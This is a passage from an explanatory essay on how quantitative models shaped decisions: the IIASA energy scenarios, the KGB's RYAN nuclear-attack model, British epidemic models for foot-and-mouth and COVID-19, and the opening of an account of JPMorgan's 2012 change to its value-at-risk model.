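Brian Wynne, who worked alongside Keepin at IIASA, was at first only mildly interested to hear that some energy models did very little. He was provoked to write when colleagues told Keepin, rather patronisingly, that everybody in the field already knew this. Wynne compared their response with what the team had published and what other experts believed. The team had described the scenarios as "derived by using a linked set of models and procedures", and the other experts were surprised by how little the models had done.

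Wynne concluded that the models mattered chiefly as a source of authority. In his view, systems analysts had come to need formal models to be credible, and a judgement that had passed through a computer no longer looked like a judgement. He argued that scientists can ask for trust on two grounds. They can say that anybody competent can check their work, which they must then publish in full, or they can cite long experience and a good record, and must then admit that they are offering an opinion. He thought the study tried to "reap the benefits, yet avoid the disciplines" of both. Its publicity emphasised mathematics and objectivity, but when Keepin examined the mathematics, the study's defenders replied that its findings rested mainly on informal judgement.

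Wynne gives stronger evidence of how the team presented its models than of how policymakers received them. He quotes a US congressman who admired the study's "elegant and coherent system solution to a global problem", and he notes that later work on energy and climate used the scenarios as its frame of reference. Häfele said that the study had influenced energy discussions in several governments. None of this shows that anyone ordered a reactor because of the study. Keepin's example of a calculation that influenced spending comes from a different study, from 1966, which gave the breeder reactor a clear cost advantage. The West German government used that study to justify spending 96 million marks on two prototypes, and a later investigation found that some of the inputs had been tuned to favour the breeder.

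Because there was no definite decision, nobody in office had to answer for the scenarios either. Schrattenholzer noted that there are no decision-makers at the global level, and thought this perhaps lucky, since the team could not be faulted for failing to involve them. Team members did answer for their work under their own names. IIASA issued both critiques and the rebuttal as working papers, which few institutions would have done. Keepin then repeated his findings in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), published in *Policy Sciences*, and the journal also printed Häfele and Rogner's reply.

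### How the scenarios held up

*The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*, a 1993 IIASA reprint of Schrattenholzer (1992), compares the scenarios with actual energy use up to 1990 and, for later years, with projections collected from other analysts. Those projections could contain the same mistakes as the scenarios.

The High scenario was already out of date, and the team had dropped it in a 1983 revision. The Low scenario came closest to the world's actual energy use up to 1990, and its total for 2020 was only about 5% above the middle of the newer projections. Schrattenholzer pointed out that most of the critics had offered no figures of their own. One exception was a group led by José Goldemberg, which projected less energy use for 2020 than the world had already reached in 1990, although it was describing a future it wanted rather than one it expected.

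He also recalled that the designers had wanted a 50% chance that real demand would fall between the High and Low scenarios. That probability made the range a forecast, so it is reasonable to judge the scenarios by what happened. It also weakens the rebuttal's claim that Keepin was wrong to treat them as predictions.

Keepin tested the supply mix but never tested the team's judgement about population, growth and habits. The Low scenario's success with total demand supports that judgement, but its largest error was in the supply mix. It projected at least three times as much nuclear power for 2020 as the middle of the newer projections. The error was partly due to cost and partly to the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which happened after the team had fixed most of its assumptions. But the team had a warning from elsewhere in the study, where colleagues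 had used a much simpler method that extended the historical pace at which one fuel replaces another. Their results had suggested that nuclear power's early growth was faster than anything seen before.

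## The KGB's computer model of nuclear attack risk, 1979–1989

Unlike IIASA, which printed its critics' papers alongside its own, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, kept its model secret, although it dealt with the more urgent question of whether the United States was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB called the programme RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". US documents often use VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". The programme had two parts, which later accounts tend to merge. A computer model compared Soviet and American strength, and intelligence officers around the world watched for signs that the West was preparing to strike.

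Most of what outsiders know about the computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The independent Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It never saw the model's data, and censors have blacked out much of what it wrote about its sources. The KGB's watch for signs of an attack is better documented, because some of the KGB's instructions and many East German files have survived.

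### A score for Soviet power

According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer.

The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning committee supplied secret data on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The software then calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

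| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The KGB's result for 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also reported a claim that the Soviet Union would then attack first, within a few weeks, but it found no link between the model and military plans, and no sign that the Politburo had prepared for any particular score.

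The score measured power, not intentions. To infer intentions from it, KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. On that assumption, a weaker Soviet economy meant a greater danger of war, regardless of American plans. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982, did not always reason this way. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Americans wanted superiority to "checkmate" the Soviet Union without starting a war, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong."

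Nobody could validate the thresholds, because no country had ever launched a nuclear strike on another nuclear power. Modest errors could also change the result. If the 1984 figure was an eighth too high, the Soviet Union had already reached the critical threshold, and if it was a quarter too low, the Soviet Union was safe. Errors of either size seem quite possible in a sum of 40,000 weighted judgements.

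The Board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it concluded that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". Soviet leaders also had reasons outside the model to fear an American attack. By the Board's account, Soviet radar before the early 1980s could probably give only about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union kept no long-range bombers ready for immediate take-off and normally had more than 80% of its missile submarines in port.

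### The watch for signs of attack

In May 1981 Andropov told a closed meeting of KGB officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), an American research group that obtains and publishes secret documents, found the text in the Ukrainian KGB archive. His reasons for giving the order then are less certain. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, reports that a computer-based KGB estimate had indicated early that year that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, but his source is a newspaper article. Fischer also points to American ships and aircraft, which had begun probing Soviet defences near the border a few months earlier.

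In February 1983 KGB headquarters ordered its stations in NATO countries to keep a "continual watch" for preparations for a nuclear attack. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the KGB calculated that they could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes. Radar would give too little warning of a launch, so officers had to detect the preparations beforehand.

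By 1986 the list of signs had grown to 292 indicators, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. They included unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, the transfer of government records to protected storage and the mass slaughter of livestock. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated files with commentary, note that some of these signs mirrored how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. Others were more sensible, and the watchers correctly identified the aircraft from which an American president would direct a nuclear war.

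East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%, "albeit in varying degrees". That figure doesn't measure how well the indicators would predict an attack. An officer could count the cars at the White House every night without knowing what number would indicate preparations for war. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that either service had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would constitute a warning.

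The head of that East German service, Markus Wolf, later called the exercise a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoir. That account may be self-serving, but Wolf had put milder doubts in writing in August 1984. He noted that earlier Soviet plans for using computers had sometimes come to nothing, and that analysts had to keep asking whether a development really was a crisis. He still carried out his orders, including setting up a centre to monitor the indicators around the clock.

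### How the reports confirmed the fear

Headquarters began the watch assuming that an attack might be coming. It told each station which signs to look for and required a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said officers had to "report alarming information" even when they doubted it. None of the London officers assigned to the task believed an attack was close, according to the Board, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

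The reports sent to Moscow omitted these doubts. In March 1984 the London station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB cables usually left out specific sources, so the reader in Moscow could not easily tell that the story came from a newspaper. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs.

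Headquarters then treated the answers to its own questions as evidence. It praised the London station's work and singled out the blood-donor report as especially interesting. It also sent the station its own alarming interpretations. For example, it called a NATO proposal for better crisis communications a sign of preparations for a sudden attack. Headquarters used the growing file to justify asking for more reports. Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle".

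A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a circle can turn a faint suspicion into near-certainty. Suppose Moscow puts the chance of an attack at 2%. It believes that a station is nine times as likely to report a blood drive if an attack is coming as it is in peacetime. The rule for updating the odds is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the report if not)

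One report raises the chance of an attack from 2% to about 16%, and three independent reports raise it to 94%. But if officers forward every blood drive they read about, a report is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming. The ratio is then 1, so the chance is still 2% after three reports. By demanding alarming reports, headquarters had made them nearly worthless as evidence, and it could have learned this only by asking how its officers chose what to send.

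The London examples date from early 1984, after the most dangerous months of the war scare, and probably come from Gordievsky. Andropov died in February 1984. The Board thought that the sense of urgency had faded by the middle of that year, but the bureaucracy kept growing. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for RYAN with 300 posts, of which it had filled 50. The monthly reports that Schaefer and colleagues published continue until April 1989. The last KGB chairman, Vadim Bakatin, dismissed the programme as "window dressing".

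### How close was war in November 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Board reported an unusually large Soviet response. Soviet forces flew nuclear weapons from storage to combat units by helicopter and grounded their aircraft except for more than 36 intelligence flights. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram, sent to KGB stations on 8 or 9 November, that reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to an attack might have begun. The Board concluded that some Soviet military leaders may have feared a real attack, but that "the depth of that concern is difficult to gauge".

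The historian Simon Miles rejects the idea of a near-war in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). In his account, RYAN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been taken. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic business, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came before it. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported that the alliance was not preparing for war. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in an archive, and Miles traces most of the published case for a near-war to four versions of Gordievsky's recollections.

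Miles also argues that the Soviet bloc ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, when frightened leaders would have been most watchful. This point is weaker than the others because the Board says only that the alert had ended by 11 November.

The National Security Archive maintains that the danger was serious. It cites the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, who warned a week after the exercise that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. It also cites the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that Andropov, while still head of the KGB, had believed the Reagan administration was preparing for war. But it concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

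Both sides cite the same missile officer, Viktor Yesin. He remembered that his forces went on combat alert and that their commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. Both recollections can be true, since an army may take precautions against an attack it does not expect.

Miles has the better evidence on whether leaders considered striking first. His evidence is less conclusive about fear in general, because much of the KGB's archive remains closed and his Soviet witnesses had reason to play down any panic. His point that the computing was unfinished also does not rule out the reporting loop, because officers could send misleading cables without a computer. Even Fischer, who had concluded in 1997 that the war scare was real, later wrote that he had been "the most culpable" of those mesmerised by Gordievsky's stark accounts.

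The evidence therefore supports the view that Soviet anxiety was real and the reporting system was badly designed, but not the claim that a computer nearly started a war. Popular accounts go further. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* claims in its headline that the program helped the country "decide when to launch a nuclear war". In *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, Blank (2021) blames the danger largely on software and presents the episode as a warning about military AI. Researchers have since explored that worry by putting language models through simulated nuclear crises. Blank also counts the 292 indicators among the 40,000 factors in the program of 1981, although the KGB and its allies did not settle the list of indicators until 1986.

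### The Board's remedy

The Board criticized American analysts, who had made the opposite error. In May and August 1984, official US estimates stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit. It wanted them to carry out what it called a comparative risk assessment in such cases, instead of seeking a single conclusion.

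Analysts would first write out each major interpretation of the evidence as a full scenario. They would then give each scenario one weight for its rough probability and another for the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. The Board sketched three scenarios for 1984. The percentages below are invented, but they follow the Board's view that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought the third less likely than the others.

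| Scenario | Probability (illustrative) | Harm if wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders are spreading propaganda to slow the US arms build-up | 55% | Limited |
| Kremlin factions are exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons | 30% | Limited |
| Soviet leaders genuinely fear an American first strike | 15% | Very great, because a provocative exercise could set off a war |

A president who saw only the first weight would treat the Soviet warnings as propaganda. With both weights, the president could still think propaganda was the most likely explanation, but would plan military exercises to allow for the possibility that the fear was real. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of US forces. The Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct,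 not informed guidance". Perroots's protest when he retired in 1989 led to the Board's review.

The method would have helped the KGB too, if its analysts had weighed both the probability of every scenario and the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. RYAN concentrated on one possible mistake, missing an attack. Moscow could also have done enormous harm by wrongly rejecting a second scenario, in which the West was arming and rehearsing but had no intention of attacking, because the Soviet Union might then have started the war itself. The probabilities matter as much as the potential harm. An analyst who considers only the worst outcome will always find a reason to prepare for an attack, and those preparations may frighten the other side.

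The Board did not want rival teams arguing for their favourite answers, or bland reports that hid their writers' views. It also recommended listing future events that would change the odds, so that readers could tell when an estimate was out of date. It doubted that any reorganisation would make analysts work this way, and thought they would do so only if policymakers insisted on it.

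## Epidemic models in Britain: the 2001 livestock cull and COVID-19

In March 2001, British ministers had to choose between culling healthy animals, perhaps needlessly, and sparing them at the risk of a larger foot-and-mouth epidemic. The disease seldom kills adult cattle, sheep or pigs, but it makes them ill, spreads fast and closes export markets. At least 57 farms already had the virus when vets confirmed the first case on 20 February. By the time the government banned livestock movements three days later, infected sheep had passed through several livestock markets.

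At first, the agriculture ministry's models were a better guide to the epidemic than its minister's public statements. On 11 March, with 164 confirmed cases, Nick Brown said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day his scientists reported a tentative estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 cases in total, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), the report of the government-commissioned, independent Lessons to be Learned Inquiry. The final count was 2,026 infected farms.

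### The case for killing the neighbours' animals

The traditional policy was to kill the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms with a known link to an infected one. The new proposal, later called the contiguous cull, was to kill those on neighbouring farms as well, whether or not they looked ill. A formula in Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, adapted from one of the 2001 models, shows the reasoning:

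rate at which farm A infects farm B = infectiousness of A × susceptibility of B × K(distance from A to B)

The first two terms depend on how many cattle and sheep each farm has. K shrinks with distance, and the modellers estimated it from vets' tracing of earlier infections. For each day, the computer applies the formula to every pair of farms and randomly determines which infections occur. The modellers can then add a culling rule and see how many farms lose their animals.

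*The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), by Sir John Bourn, head of Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, describes the evidence that persuaded ministers to cull animals on farms neighbouring infected ones. Farms within 1.5 kilometres of an infected farm had a 17% chance of becoming infected later. Vets were typically diagnosing cattle two days after the first signs of illness and sheep after five days or more, so the virus could spread before anyone noticed it. The cull would remove these undetected infections and leave fewer animals for the virus to infect.

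Whether this saves farms depends on how fast the disease is already spreading. Suppose 100 farms are infected, and a wider cull would halve the spread at a cost of four healthy neighbouring farms for each infected one. These numbers are invented:

| New infections caused by each infected farm before the wider cull | Farms lost without the wider cull | Farms lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | More than 10,000 in the tenth round of infection alone | 2,500 |
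| 0.8 | 500 | About 830 |

In the first row, the cull turns a growing epidemic into a shrinking one. In the second, the epidemic would have died out anyway, and the cull mostly adds healthy farms to the losses. Much of the later dispute was about which row described Britain in late March 2001.

On 21 March 2001, the epidemiologists advising the government warned that the foot-and-mouth epidemic would keep growing exponentially, with a worst case of about 1,000 new cases a day by mid-May. Two days later the government decided on the contiguous cull, which aimed to slaughter livestock on infected farms within 24 hours and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. The policy took effect on 27 March. By 29 March, better data and a refined model had reduced the worst case to about 400 a day, which would still have been a disaster but was less than half the figure ministers had used to make their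 decision. The Scientist reported that the Imperial College team's paper recommending rapid culling appeared in *Science* in mid-April, more than two weeks after the policy took effect.

### How many animals died

Counts of the dead animals differ widely because they cover different animals. Bourn gives more than six million, with over four million killed to control the disease and over two million killed for welfare reasons, many of them stranded by the movement ban. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, list about 4.2 million animals in the ministry's disease control database and another 2.3 million welfare deaths outside it. The University of Warwick's *Impact*, an account by one of the modelling groups, says nearly five million died because of infection or were killed to control its spread. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor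 (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put the deaths from the epidemic and its control at about ten million. The ministry's database left out many newborn lambs and calves, which may explain part of the gap.

None of these figures covers the contiguous cull alone. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) attributes nearly six million deaths to that policy, but this total includes the welfare deaths and every other kind of cull. The number of farms gives a better idea of the contiguous cull's share. The authorities killed animals on 3,619 farms neighbouring infected ones, on 1,423 classed as other dangerous contacts, and on about 3,260 in separate local culls, mostly of sheep within three kilometres of an infected farm.

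### Was the epidemic already shrinking?

Kitching and colleagues charged that "unvalidated predictive models" had driven the culling policy, and called the episode an abuse of models "in the interests of scientific opportunism". In *Destructive tension* (2011), Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues concluded that the movement ban and the traditional slaughter policy had brought the spread of infection under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. They also objected to the models' inputs, including data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock numbers and highly improbable assumptions about when infected herds give off virus and how much.

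The dates support them on the turning point. Confirmed cases peaked on 30 March, three days after the contiguous cull took effect. An animal must catch the virus, fall ill and be seen by a vet before it counts as a case, so most of the infections behind that peak must have happened before 27 March, and the cull can hardly have prevented them.

The policy could still have made the decline faster, but slaughter on infected farms sped up at the same time. The share of these farms where all the animals were killed within 24 hours of the farmer's report rose from 14% before 27 March to 51% afterwards. Army logistics officers had also just arrived. As with the New York fire closures, comparing before and after the policy can't isolate its effect.

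Bourn found that cases fell much as Imperial's team had predicted on 29 March for the full policy, and more sharply at first. But officials never carried out the full policy. They spared a seventh of the neighbouring farms on their list, and fewer than half of the farms with usable records met the 48-hour target. If cases fell this quickly under a weaker policy than the model assumed, the model probably overestimated the spread.

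The modellers replied with simulations of what would have happened under other policies. Tildesley and colleagues kept the other culls at their 2001 levels and varied the contiguous cull:

| Policy | Farms losing animals, average | Range covering 95% of simulations | Average duration, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | | 220 |
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 9,499–16,188 | 346 |
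| Contiguous cull aimed at the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 | 9,105–13,186 | 234 |
| All neighbouring farms | 9,223 | 7,525–11,040 | 195 |

On average, simulated outbreaks were larger and longer when fewer neighbouring farms were culled, but the ranges are wide, and some simulated epidemics without the contiguous cull were smaller than the real one. The Warwick group's more dramatic claim, that more than three times as many farms would have suffered, is about a different policy, in which vets would have killed animals only on infected farms and spared every dangerous contact.

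The simulations are also weaker evidence than they look, because the modellers fitted the model to an epidemic with a cull and had no epidemic without one to test it on. In 2008 they did run a useful check, fitting the model only to regional totals and then comparing its predictions with individual farms. It correctly identified between 5% and 15% of the farms that had reported infection. Two runs of the same model agreed with each other about as rarely, so most of the misses came from chance. The model could reproduce the course of an epidemic in a region but could not predict which farms would catch the disease. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* suggests that part of the remaining error came from treating the landscape as uniform.

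Tildesley and fellow modellers cite research suggesting that the infection was present on as little as a few per cent of the farms culled as a precaution. Officials had mainly picked small sheep farms, though cattle farms were at greater risk. The modellers argue that the cull still helped because it left fewer farms for the virus to reach. They acknowledge, however, that killing uninfected stock had never been an explicit aim. Farmers had heard that their animals had probably been exposed to the virus, but if the modellers are right, much of the benefit came from killing uninfected animals.

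The epidemic probably began to decline before the contiguous cull could have had much effect, and the cull may then have shortened it by an unknown amount. Any benefit was probably concentrated in areas with many farms. In simulated outbreaks, the cull reduced the average loss from 9,207 farms to 6,018 when the outbreak began in Cumbria, but raised it from 30 to 32 when it began in Surrey. An earlier ban on livestock movements might have achieved more than the cull did. A government adviser estimated, from a model still in development, that a ban on 20 February would have made the epidemic a third to a half smaller. In the 2009 simulations, the contiguous cull as carried out made it about a fifth smaller.

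### Killing first, testing later

A cull can't be reversed the way a government can cancel a planned reactor or reopen a fire station, which is a reason to demand more of a model before acting on it. But in March 2001 delay could also do irreversible harm, because the disease could spread to more farms each day. Nobody could have validated a model of this epidemic after a month of incomplete data. The phrase "unvalidated models" therefore understates how difficult the ministers' position was.

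The government could have applied the culling policy more selectively. Alex Donaldson, a virologist who advised the ministry and later wrote *Destructive tension* with Mansley, argued for killing exposed sheep, in which the disease is hard to see, while watching cattle closely and killing them only if they fell ill. But by 20 March the ministry had too few vets to visit the 8,365 farms that needed checking every 48 hours, and in Cumbria it gave up these patrols altogether. The shortage made an automatic rule attractive, regardless of the models' results about the virus. On 26 April, when more vets were available, the ministry let them assess the risk to cattle and some rare sheep breeds farm by farm. In Wales the rural affairs minister had insisted on local assessment from the start.

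Responsibility for the cull is hard to assign. The government's Chief Scientific Adviser presented the modellers' analyses, ministers adopted the policy, and vets applied it with varying discretion. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry thought the culls had helped control the disease, but called the way officials extended them "haphazard and messy". It declined to blame individuals and recommended that the department admit the government had made mistakes.

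### Report 9 and its conditions

Neil Ferguson, who had led Imperial's foot-and-mouth modelling, also led the team behind the best-known model result of the COVID-19 pandemic. Imperial's *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020, estimated that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. It estimated that about 250,000 would die under a policy of "mitigation", in which sick people and their households stayed at home and people over 70 reduced their contacts.

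Both figures depended on conditions. The higher one assumed that the government would do nothing and that nobody would change their behaviour, which the report itself called unlikely. It also assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. In the simulation, 81% of the population caught the virus. Rough arithmetic gives almost the same answer:

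65 million people × 81% infected × 0.9% dying ≈ 475,000 deaths

The detailed simulation was more useful for comparing policies because it followed people through homes, schools and workplaces. The estimate of 250,000 deaths under mitigation was calculated as if every patient could get treatment, although demand for intensive care would peak at eight or more times the number of beds. The report concluded that the only workable strategy was "suppression", which meant reducing the whole population's contacts, possibly until a vaccine arrived. The team had not rebuilt the model, and a Financial Times article reposted by John Menadue attributes the starkness of the conclusion to new Italian data on how many patients needed intensive care.

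The report's figure of 510,000 deaths was a scenario for a Britain that took no action. Because Britain took a great deal of action, comparing the figure with the number of people who actually died is a mistake, though a common one, and nobody can ever check the figure against events. The report also explicitly left out the economic and ethical consequences of each strategy, so it could show that suppression would save the most lives but not whether the lives saved justified those consequences.

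### How far CovidSim's results moved

CovidSim, the program behind the report, was adapted from an older model of pandemic influenza. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021), Edeling and colleagues tested how much its output depended on its inputs. The program had 940 inputs, too many to try in every combination, so the researchers varied several at once and used an algorithm to direct further runs towards the inputs that changed the predicted deaths most.

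Edeling and colleagues found that 19 inputs mattered most, and that CovidSim magnified uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300%. Three inputs accounted for most of the variation: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contacts. Nobody could have known the effect of social distancing accurately in March 2020, because the country had never tried it. Even allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, CovidSim matched the recorded deaths poorly. The researchers concluded that uncertainty about the model's structure and the chosen scenario also needed study.

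The projected death tolls therefore deserved much less confidence than their precision suggested. The case against mitigation was more robust. Even if the report had overstated peak demand for intensive care threefold, there would still have been more than two patients for every bed. In the IIASA study, by contrast, a price difference of 2% determined which reactor the model built.

### What officials asked for in December 2021

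By late 2021 most British adults had been vaccinated, and a new variant, Omicron, was spreading fast. SAGE, the scientific group that advises the government in emergencies, published scenarios with up to 6,000 deaths a day. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had also published pessimistic scenarios. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan noticed that the School's model assumed Omicron was as deadly as the previous variant, Delta, although evidence from South Africa suggested it was milder. When they changed that one assumption, the projected number of hospital beds filled by COVID patients at the end of January was only a third of the peak a year earlier, which hospitals could manage without further restrictions.

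On 18 December, the journalist Fraser Nelson asked Graham Medley on Twitter why the modellers had left out such a scenario. Medley was a professor at the School and chaired SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that reported to SAGE. He replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He explained that policy teams discussed their needs with the modellers, and that decision-makers were generally interested only in "situations where decisions have to be made". Nelson published the exchange as *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*.

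Nelson took this to mean that officials were getting worst cases with no indication of how likely they were. Freedman replied in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* that critics had misread Medley, though he thought Medley had invited the confusion. Commissioning work in this way was sensible because ministers would not need to do anything if Omicron turned out to be mild. They needed to know how bad it could get and how much each restriction would help. A year later Medley told Nelson that the modellers had made sure the people they briefed understood, as Nelson reported in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*.

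The same scenarios become misleading when somebody uses them to decide whether to act at all. Suppose Omicron might be as severe as Delta, half as severe or a quarter as severe, and officials ask only about the first possibility, because only then would they have a decision to make. The modellers vary the restrictions, dates and rates of spread, and produce thirty curves. All thirty assume the most severe virus, because the officials' request did. Every curve may be correct, but the range between the highest and the lowest looks like the full range of uncertainty when it leaves out uncertainty about severity. A sensitivity analysis of restrictions, dates and spread would not reveal the assumption, because it would keep severity fixed.

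Ministers in this position learn how much harm each outcome would do, but not how likely it is. The American advisory board that reviewed the Soviet war scare wanted leaders to see both. In Britain, outsiders could still notice the omission, because the scenarios and their assumptions were public. This supports Medley's argument in *In defence of Sage's models* that the alternative to modelling is guessing, and that a model at least makes its assumptions clear.

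The severe scenarios did not come true. More than a month after they appeared, deaths looked highly unlikely to come anywhere near even 600 a day. Medley suggested booster vaccines as one possible reason. SPI-M-O also made one explicit forecast, which PoliticsHome found was right, that daily hospital admissions in England were "highly likely" to reach 1,000 to 2,000 by the end of the year. The cabinet, informed by the scenarios, had met to consider a lockdown but did not impose one.

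The scenarios published in December 2021 concentrated on the severe case, whereas before the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic officials had planned only for the likely one. The agriculture ministry followed European guidance and assumed in its contingency plans that no more than ten farms would be infected at any one time. Because it considered no other scenario, it gave little thought to what a large epidemic would do to tourism and other rural businesses. The public inquiry into the pandemic has since recommended planning for multiple scenarios, both before and during an emergency, in a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

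### The COVID-19 Inquiry on models and decisions

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported on political decision-making in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* rejects the criticism that the first lockdown was wrong and finds that it came too late. By 13 March 2020, three days before *Report 9* appeared, it was already clear that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. *Report 9* therefore cannot have been the only reason for the change of policy, although it became the most famous one.

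The Inquiry also relied on a model for its best-known estimate, that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Like the simulations of 2001 without the contiguous cull, this estimate describes events that never happened. The claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths is well supported, because infections were rising steeply and each day's delay allowed more of them. The exact number is much less certain, since it depends on how people would have behaved during that extra week.

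The Inquiry gave weight to the severe Omicron scenario, which Nelson thought the modellers had overemphasised. More than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, even with a milder virus and a vaccinated population. The Inquiry concluded that the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. The modellers were therefore right to include the severe scenario, but ministers also needed the mild one alongside it, with a judgement of how likely each was.

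Formally, SAGE advised and ministers decided. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) complained that the slogan "following the science" obscured this division, because scientific evidence is only one of the things a government must weigh. The slogan could make a political choice look like a technical result, as "objective analysis" had done for New York's fire commissioner. The Inquiry found that the cabinet, which should have done this weighing, was often left out of decisions.

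The Inquiry praised SAGE's advice but found that the government had limited its usefulness by not stating clear objectives. In his written evidence, according to openDemocracy, Medley similarly complained that the government had not told the modellers which policies it was considering or what it would count as success, and said that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model". This is consistent with his answer to Nelson, although the two may seem to conflict. Modellers who receive a list of questions without the reasons behind them can answer each one correctly and still be unable to tell that an important question is missing. In his tweet, Medley mentioned only "policy teams", not the named commissioner that British guidance calls for.

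## Bank risk models and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

Britain's epidemic modellers worked for officials who set their questions. Bank traders have a more direct interest in a risk model, because its result can determine how much they may trade. In January 2012, the American bank JPMorgan Chase replaced a model that showed one of its offices exceeding its risk limit. The new model halved the reported risk, and the portfolio responsible for the breach later lost about $6 billion.

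### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a risk model estimates a portfolio's 95% one-day VaR at $10 million, the portfolio should lose more than that on 5% of trading days, or about 12 or 13 days a year.

One common method calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past year, then finds the loss that only the worst 5% of days exceed. This puts shares, bonds and more complicated contracts on one scale, so managers can give each office a single limit.

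VaR does not show how bad the worst days are. These two invented portfolios have the same VaR:

| Over 100 trading days | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary days | A gain, or a loss of up to $10m | A gain, or a loss of up to $10m |
| 4 bad days | $12m lost each day | $12m lost each day |
| The worst day | $15m lost | $600m lost |
| 95% one-day VaR | $10m | $10m |
| Average loss on the five worst days | $12.6m | $129.6m |

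The last row shows expected shortfall, which does distinguish the two. A one-day figure can also mislead when a bank owns so much of something that selling it would take weeks, because prices may move much further in that time than in a day.

### The limit and the new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge, meaning it should gain when the bank's loans lost value. Most of what outsiders know about the portfolio comes from two investigations, one by a task force of the bank's own managers, which reported in January 2013, and one by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which reported that March.

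According to the subcommittee, the face value of the portfolio's contracts rose from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Senior managers had told the office to reduce the capital its holdings tied up. Selling would have been expensive, so the traders bought new contracts that were supposed to offset the old ones.

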